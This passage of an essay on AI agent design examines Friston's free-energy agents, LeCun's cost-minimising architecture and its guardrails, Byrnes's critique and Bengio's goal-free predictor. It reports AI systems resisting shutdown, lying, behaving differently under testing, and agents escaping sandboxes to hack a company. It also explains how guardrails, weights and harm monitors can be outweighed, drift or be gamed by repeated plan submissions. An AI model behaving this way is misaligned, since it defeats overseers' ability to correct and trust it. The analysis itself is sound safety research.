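This works, but the agent's behaviour now depends on the set point, and an agent that minimises surprise can still favour the dark room if the room meets its needs. A delivery robot that expected only a full battery could stay beside its charger for ever. Its designer would also have to make it expect to deliver parcels, which is another way of specifying a goal.

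Friston and others also reply that an agent which plans ahead should consider what it could learn. In later versions of the theory, the agent chooses actions by their "expected free energy", which is lower for actions that lead to preferred observations or reduce uncertainty about the world. If a parcel is equally likely to be on either of two shelves, looking at one removes ln 2 (about 0.7) nats of uncertainty. Sitting in the dark removes none, so the robot has a reason to turn on the light.

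This kind of curiosity fades as the agent learns. In a small building, the robot would soon know where everything is, and then only its preferences would keep it out of the dark. Outside, there is nearly always more to learn, so an agent that values information for its own sake may never stop exploring. A target was attractive because the agent could settle after reaching it. Adding curiosity to get the agent out of the dark room gives up some of that benefit, so the designer may have to limit how much the agent will do to satisfy its curiosity.

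## LeCun's proposal for agents that minimise cost as they act

Agents in Friston's theory choose actions by predicting their consequences. The machines Yann LeCun wants to build would do the same, but minimise a cost instead of surprise. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) presents the design as a vision that will probably take many years to realise. His safety claim is easier to assess for this design than for cost minimisers in general, because he specifies where the cost comes from and when the agent uses it.

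### The parts of the agent

The agent has six modules:

- Perception turns sensor readings into a representation of the current state, which is a list of numbers that keeps what matters for the task.
- The world model predicts how this representation will change after a proposed series of actions. It may predict several outcomes when the future is uncertain.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort.
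- The actor proposes actions and looks for a series with a low total cost.
- The short-term memory stores past and predicted states with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

The cost module has two parts. Designers write the intrinsic cost, which scores the state as it is, and the agent can't change it. The critic is a network that learns to estimate the intrinsic cost still to come. Each part combines several terms:

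C(s) = Σ uᵢICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼTCⱼ(s)

Here the ICᵢ are the intrinsic costs, the TCⱼ are the critic's estimates, and the configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ. For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic costs for low battery charge, excessive force and dangerous heat. He also suggests that it have drives to stand up, explore, and seek people's company and praise, and that it find people's pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a cost for violating hard-coded constraints on behaviour.

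The critic learns by comparing a remembered state with the intrinsic cost some time later. In the simplest version, it reduces the squared error

(IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ))²

If a robot passes the last charger and its battery runs flat ten minutes later, the critic learns to give a high cost to passing that charger with little charge left. The actor can then avoid the mistake without predicting all ten minutes.

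### One decision

Suppose the delivery robot is crossing a lobby and a person is standing in its way. It can swing out to one side and pass the person at a distance of x metres. The designer charges x² for the detour and 2(3 − x)² for passing closer than three metres. The robot decides as follows:

1. Perception estimates the positions of the robot, the person and the door.
2. The actor proposes going straight ahead, with x = 0.
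3. The world model predicts that the robot will hit the person.
4. The cost module adds up the cost of the predicted path, which is 18.
5. The actor calculates that the cost would fall if x rose, and tries 1.2 metres, which costs 7.9. It then tries 1.7 metres, at a cost of 6.3, and eventually settles on 2 metres, at a cost of 6.
6. The robot makes the first move of this path, observes the result and starts again.

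The agent predicts the collision without experiencing it. LeCun describes the procedure as model predictive control, a method for planning under constraints, with a learned model and a partly learned cost. Some choices, such as going left or right at a fork, give the actor no gradient to follow, so it has to search through the options instead.

LeCun calls this kind of planning Mode 2. It uses the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. In Mode 1, a policy network chooses an action directly from the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost. The agent can train this network to imitate its own Mode 2 decisions, much as a person practises a skill until it needs little thought.

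### How this differs from training on reward

LeCun accepts that a cost is a negative reward, but he distinguishes his design from most reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from the environment and the agent discovers it by acting. In his design, the cost is a function inside the agent. The agent can apply it to a predicted state and calculate how to improve a plan before carrying it out.

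LeCun gives the example of a self-driving car, which may need thousands of trials to learn through reinforcement learning to slow down for a bend. People know enough physics to foresee that they would skid if they took the bend too fast. A car that could predict this would be safer than one that learned by trial and error alone, provided that its model of the world was accurate for skids it had never experienced.

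The agent uses its cost every time it plans, so designers can also change its behaviour by changing the cost, without retraining the agent. This supports LeCun's reply in the 2019 debate that designers can add terms to an objective when unforeseen behaviour appears.

But arguments about power-seeking by optimal agents also apply more directly to an agent that plans. A policy trained on reward may end up pursuing something else, as Turner argued, whereas an agent that plans in Mode 2 explicitly searches for the lowest predicted cost. A planner that maximised reward would share both the advantages and this problem.

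### Pleasure as a negative cost

LeCun lets pleasure have a negative cost, so his design lacks the lower bound of zero that his later post about "doomers" relies on. If praise from a person has a cost of −1 per minute, the total cost reaches −60 after an hour and −1,440 after a day, and it keeps falling for as long as the praise continues.

Adding 1 to the cost of every minute would restore the lower bound on cost. But the actor compares plans of the same length, so every plan's cost would rise by the same amount, and the robot would seek praise just as persistently.

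LeCun also describes the agent's overall objective as minimising average energy. The average can't fall below −1 in this example, but the robot still has no reason to stop collecting praise.

### What a guardrail can guarantee

In an interview with *TIME*, LeCun proposes hard-wired objectives so that a system "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". The weighted sum in his 2022 design does not guarantee this, because a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh any finite cost for crossing a guardrail.

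For example, if the robot in the lobby puts a weight of w on its distance from the person, it minimises x² + w(3 − x)², where x is that distance in metres, and so passes 3w/(1 + w) metres from the person.

| Weight w | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing distance (metres) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.97 |

No finite weight keeps the robot a full three metres away. The designer could get the full distance by letting the actor consider only paths where x is at least 3. This makes the guardrail a constraint, which fits LeCun's word "cannot" better than a cost does.

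The weights are another weak point. The intrinsic cost is immutable, but the configurator can change how much each of its terms counts. If it lowered w from 100 to 1 for an urgent parcel, the robot would pass at half the intended distance without any change to the cost function. LeCun warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make basic drives hard to control, including the terms for safety guardrails. Fixing the weights of those terms would solve this problem.

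The configurator also directs the perception module to information relevant to the task. A toy on the floor may be irrelevant to delivering a parcel but relevant to a rule against breaking people's belongings. If the perception module leaves the toy out of its representation, no guardrail that relies on that representation can protect the toy.

A guardrail that works during planning does not cover Mode 1, in which the agent acts without planning. A Mode 1 policy only approximates the planned decisions it learned to imitate. If its error is up to 20 centimetres, a robot that learned from safe three-metre passes will sometimes pass at 2.8 metres. The agent could first check each Mode 1 action with the world model, but it would lose much of the time that Mode 1 saves.

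### Byrnes's critique

A guardrail can work exactly as written and still contain the wrong rule. Byrnes objects that LeCun does not explain how to write an intrinsic cost that would make an agent care about people. The agent's basic motives come from its intrinsic cost, so if that cost doesn't include concern for people, the agent has no other source for it.

Byrnes first argues that several of the drives LeCun suggests work against human control:

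- An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure that nobody can stop it from recharging.
- An agent that dislikes pain has a reason to prevent people from causing it.
- An agent driven by curiosity has a reason to secure interesting things to do without asking permission.

Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out may not solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive to gain control. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, but Byrnes points out that most people also have motives such as kindness and friendship, and treating an agent well won't give it those motives.

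LeCun suggests social drives, but only in a few phrases. Byrnes tries to work out how a designer might implement them. People would watch video from the robot and rate, for each frame, whether the robot was interacting with people, whether it was in their company, whether they were praising it, and whether anyone nearby was happy or in pain. Each of these would get a score from 1 to 10. A network would learn to predict a weighted combination of the scores, and the designer would then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

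Suppose the robot straps people into beds and gives them a constant supply of heroin, leaving them so delirious that they keep thanking it. The robot has company, interaction, praise and apparently happy people who feel no pain, so the network may give the scene an excellent score. Byrnes argues that nothing in the proposed cost gives a strong reason to expect the robot not to do this. He doesn't claim that it necessarily would, just as he isn't trying to get heroin himself, however good it might feel.

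The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Both will sometimes be wrong, and a search for the lowest cost favours plans whose cost they underestimate. Training on a learned cost similarly favours harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

Byrnes gives an example in which the agent enjoys watching videos of happy people, starts making its own, and discovers that certain strange textures receive extraordinarily good scores. This behaviour is harmless until the agent realises that people may want to turn the videos off.

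Byrnes thinks a suitable cost could exist, since human brains have something like an intrinsic cost and people are sometimes kind. He guesses that it would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code to write down, but thinks nobody knows what those lines are. He also warns that kindness may depend on growing up with a human body in a human community, which would be hard to reproduce for an AI.

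Byrnes's critique is stronger as evidence of a gap in LeCun's proposal than as a prediction of how the finished machine would behave. The scoring network is Byrnes's guess at what LeCun meant, and a different cost function might avoid the heroin example. But whoever claims that the design is controllable has the burden of proving it, and LeCun provides no cost function to test.

### Waiting for a better design

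LeCun's proposal is early and leaves many parts besides the cost function unfinished, so it may seem unfair to expect that function to be complete. He calls the configurator the most mysterious part and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

In his *TIME* interview, LeCun describes AI safety as a complicated engineering problem that people have not begun to solve, because they do not yet have a good design for a superintelligent system. He compares it with aviation, and the magazine's editors add that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe.

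Byrnes rejects this order of work because researchers who solve every other part of the design first may learn how to build a capable agent that does not care about people before they learn how to build one that does. LeCun's approach, like Facebook's changes to its objective, works only while designers can still correct the machine after an accident.

### A fixed cost and a changing representation

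Byrnes's scoring network takes video as input, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the representation that perception produces. This might help by describing people and their feelings more directly than pixels do. But it also creates a difficulty, which Byrnes raised in reply to a reader, because the representation changes as the agent learns while the intrinsic cost has to stay the same.

Suppose a robot's representation consists of two numbers, the distance to the nearest person followed by the battery charge. The intrinsic cost is high when the first number is below 3. After further training, perception puts the battery charge first and the distance second. The world model learns the new order too, so it predicts as well as before. But the cost function still reads the first number, so the cost is now high when the battery is nearly empty. If the battery is full, running into people does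 not raise the cost.

In a real network, the meanings of thousands of numbers might shift gradually, and nobody would notice a simple swap. Freezing perception would prevent this but limit what the agent could learn. Retraining the cost after every change would keep it matched to perception, but LeCun requires the cost to be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

One suggested compromise is to update perception and the intrinsic cost together, slowly, with people checking each new version. The cost would then be fixed only between versions. The compromise might work, but its safety would come from the people doing the checks.

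Making the cost module immutable also does not protect its inputs. A robot that finds people's pain unpleasant can lower its cost by helping them, or by leaving the room so that it no longer sees them. LeCun's critic might learn to penalise leaving if the robot tended to meet the injured people again later, but if the robot never met them again, nothing in its experience would correct the habit.

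### Whether explicit plans are easier to inspect

The best defence of the design may be that it has separate parts, unlike a single network that turns observations into actions. Byrnes agrees that this separation matters. Even if the world model and the critic each consist of a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret, engineers know where each component is stored, what it does and how it learns.

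Engineers could therefore record the robot's chosen plan, the outcome it predicted and the value of each cost term. If the robot passed too close to someone, a record that the world model had predicted a distance of three metres would point to a faulty prediction. If the model had predicted 1.5 metres, the fault would lie in the cost or its weights. Engineers could also require a person to approve unusual plans before the robot carried them out.

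The predictions of LeCun's world models are hard for a person to read. The models use a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of a future scene instead of a picture of it. They therefore do not need to predict irrelevant details, but their output is a list of numbers. Some of Byrnes's readers expect that separate networks could translate these numbers into text. A translation error could then hide the outcome that a person needed to see, particularly when the situation was unlike those in the translator's training.

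The design makes decisions easier to inspect only in Mode 2, because a robot running a practised skill in Mode 1 makes no plan that people could read.

### AMI Labs and planning with robot arms

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now pursues this research at his own company, AMI Labs. Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, identifies him as its executive chairman, and Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes it as a Paris company that builds world models for industry. Industrial machines are a good place to start because designers can measure a boiler's pressure or a robot arm's speed, so they can write many guardrails without first working out how to represent concern for people.

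Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses V-JEPA 2, a model from June 2025 that learns from video. Robot arms used the model to pick up and put down objects, without extra training for the setting, by planning towards an image of the desired result.

A planner can pursue a goal given as an image by choosing actions whose predicted outcome has a representation close to that of the image. The cost is then the distance between the two representations, which cannot be less than zero. But a cost that measures only this distance ignores everything outside the image. If the goal is a photograph of a cup on a shelf, knocking over a glass on the other side of the room adds nothing to the cost.

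The result supports LeCun's claim that an agent can plan actions with a learned world model, but it does not show whether his guardrails would work. To test that, researchers would have to forbid something that made the task easier, such as moving the arm through a space where people might put their hands, and count how often the arm did it anyway. They would also need to include situations missing from the training data, since an arm that followed the rule in familiar scenes might still break it in a new one by predicting the outcome wrongly.

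In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown University (2026) that today's AI systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world because they have no concept of how their actions might affect it. If he is right, these systems cannot predict an action's effects to check whether it would violate a guardrail.

### Rogue agents in 2026

Three months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This made LeCun's description harder to accept for software, because the agents probably needed some ability to anticipate what their actions would achieve, even if they had no separate world model of the kind he proposes.

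LeCun is not worried by this or other recent incidents. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he considers them "totally preventable" and blames poor oversight and system design. He called the sandboxes, the isolated computer environments meant to contain the agents, "leaky and horribly designed", and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

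Better sandboxes might well have prevented the attack. But if the agents did exactly what their developers asked, they did it partly by breaking into another company, which the developers presumably did not want. Russell's coffee robot illustrated the same danger, that a machine may pursue its objective by means nobody intended. LeCun's explanation therefore supports his claim that the incidents were preventable, but it is no reason to think that objectives are easy to write.

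LeCun's own design could add a second barrier besides the sandbox. An agent with a guardrail against leaving its sandbox would reject any plan it predicted would reach an outside computer, which might stop it from using a hole its engineers had missed. The engineers would still have to define what counts as leaving, and the agent would have to recognise every route out. LeCun thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Labs that leave holes in their sandboxes could make similar mistakes when writing guardrails.

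### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to begin with a system that has no goals. *AI Scientists* raises the concern that an agent with a goal may invent subgoals that nobody foresaw. An agent told to cure cancer needs subgoals such as disrupting a molecular pathway, but it may also adopt the subgoal of avoiding being turned off, and use deception to achieve it. This concern applies to LeCun's configurator, which sets the agent's subgoals by a method he has yet to work out.

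LeCun and Bengio both spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Panda reports that LeCun called the obsession with human-level AI overhyped. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Bengio described experiments in which advanced systems tried to resist shutdown, lied to achieve their goals and behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. He proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand and predict the world but, like the laws of physics, have no goals or intentions.

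LeCun's world model is also a predictor with no goal of its own. It becomes part of an agent when the designer connects it to a cost and an actor. Bengio would keep the predictor separate, and in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) he proposes using it as a guardrail that monitors agents. For example, it could estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

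This works only if the predictor remains free of hidden goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. To simplify the argument, suppose a predictor answers 100 uncertain yes-or-no questions, and only one pattern of answers would steer people towards a particular outcome. The chance that a random pattern would be that one is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

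The argument is strong if the predictor's errors are close to random, but training does not choose predictors at random and might favour one of the rare exceptions. If developers kept the versions whose answers led to the most successful projects, for instance, they would be selecting for influence over outcomes as well as accuracy, and the rarity of such predictors would offer little protection. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on training that rewards only accurate prediction. He accepts that such a system might withhold knowledge, but thinks people could trust it when it expressed high confidence.

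In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio indicated that his approach is more compatible with agency than people had realised. He agreed that he could have explained it better, because he had concentrated on predictors that are not agents. If someone used his predictor to compare many plans and always carried out the one with the lowest estimated harm, the whole system would closely resemble LeCun's agent. It would also favour plans whose harm the predictor underestimated.

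Using the predictor only to block actions avoids some of this pressure, because an agent gains nothing by lowering a plan's estimated harm further once the plan has passed. But an agent could keep submitting plans until one was accepted. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits a thousand such plans has a 63 percent chance of having at least one approved. The designer would have to limit the number of attempts or stop the agent after repeated rejections.

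Bengio's predictor would not need a fixed intrinsic cost, since people could ask it about harm in ordinary language. But Bengio warns that agents may not understand a goal stated in words as people do, and a predictor could likewise understand "harm" differently from the people who wrote the question. LeCun's designers would face the same problem when they wrote the cost.
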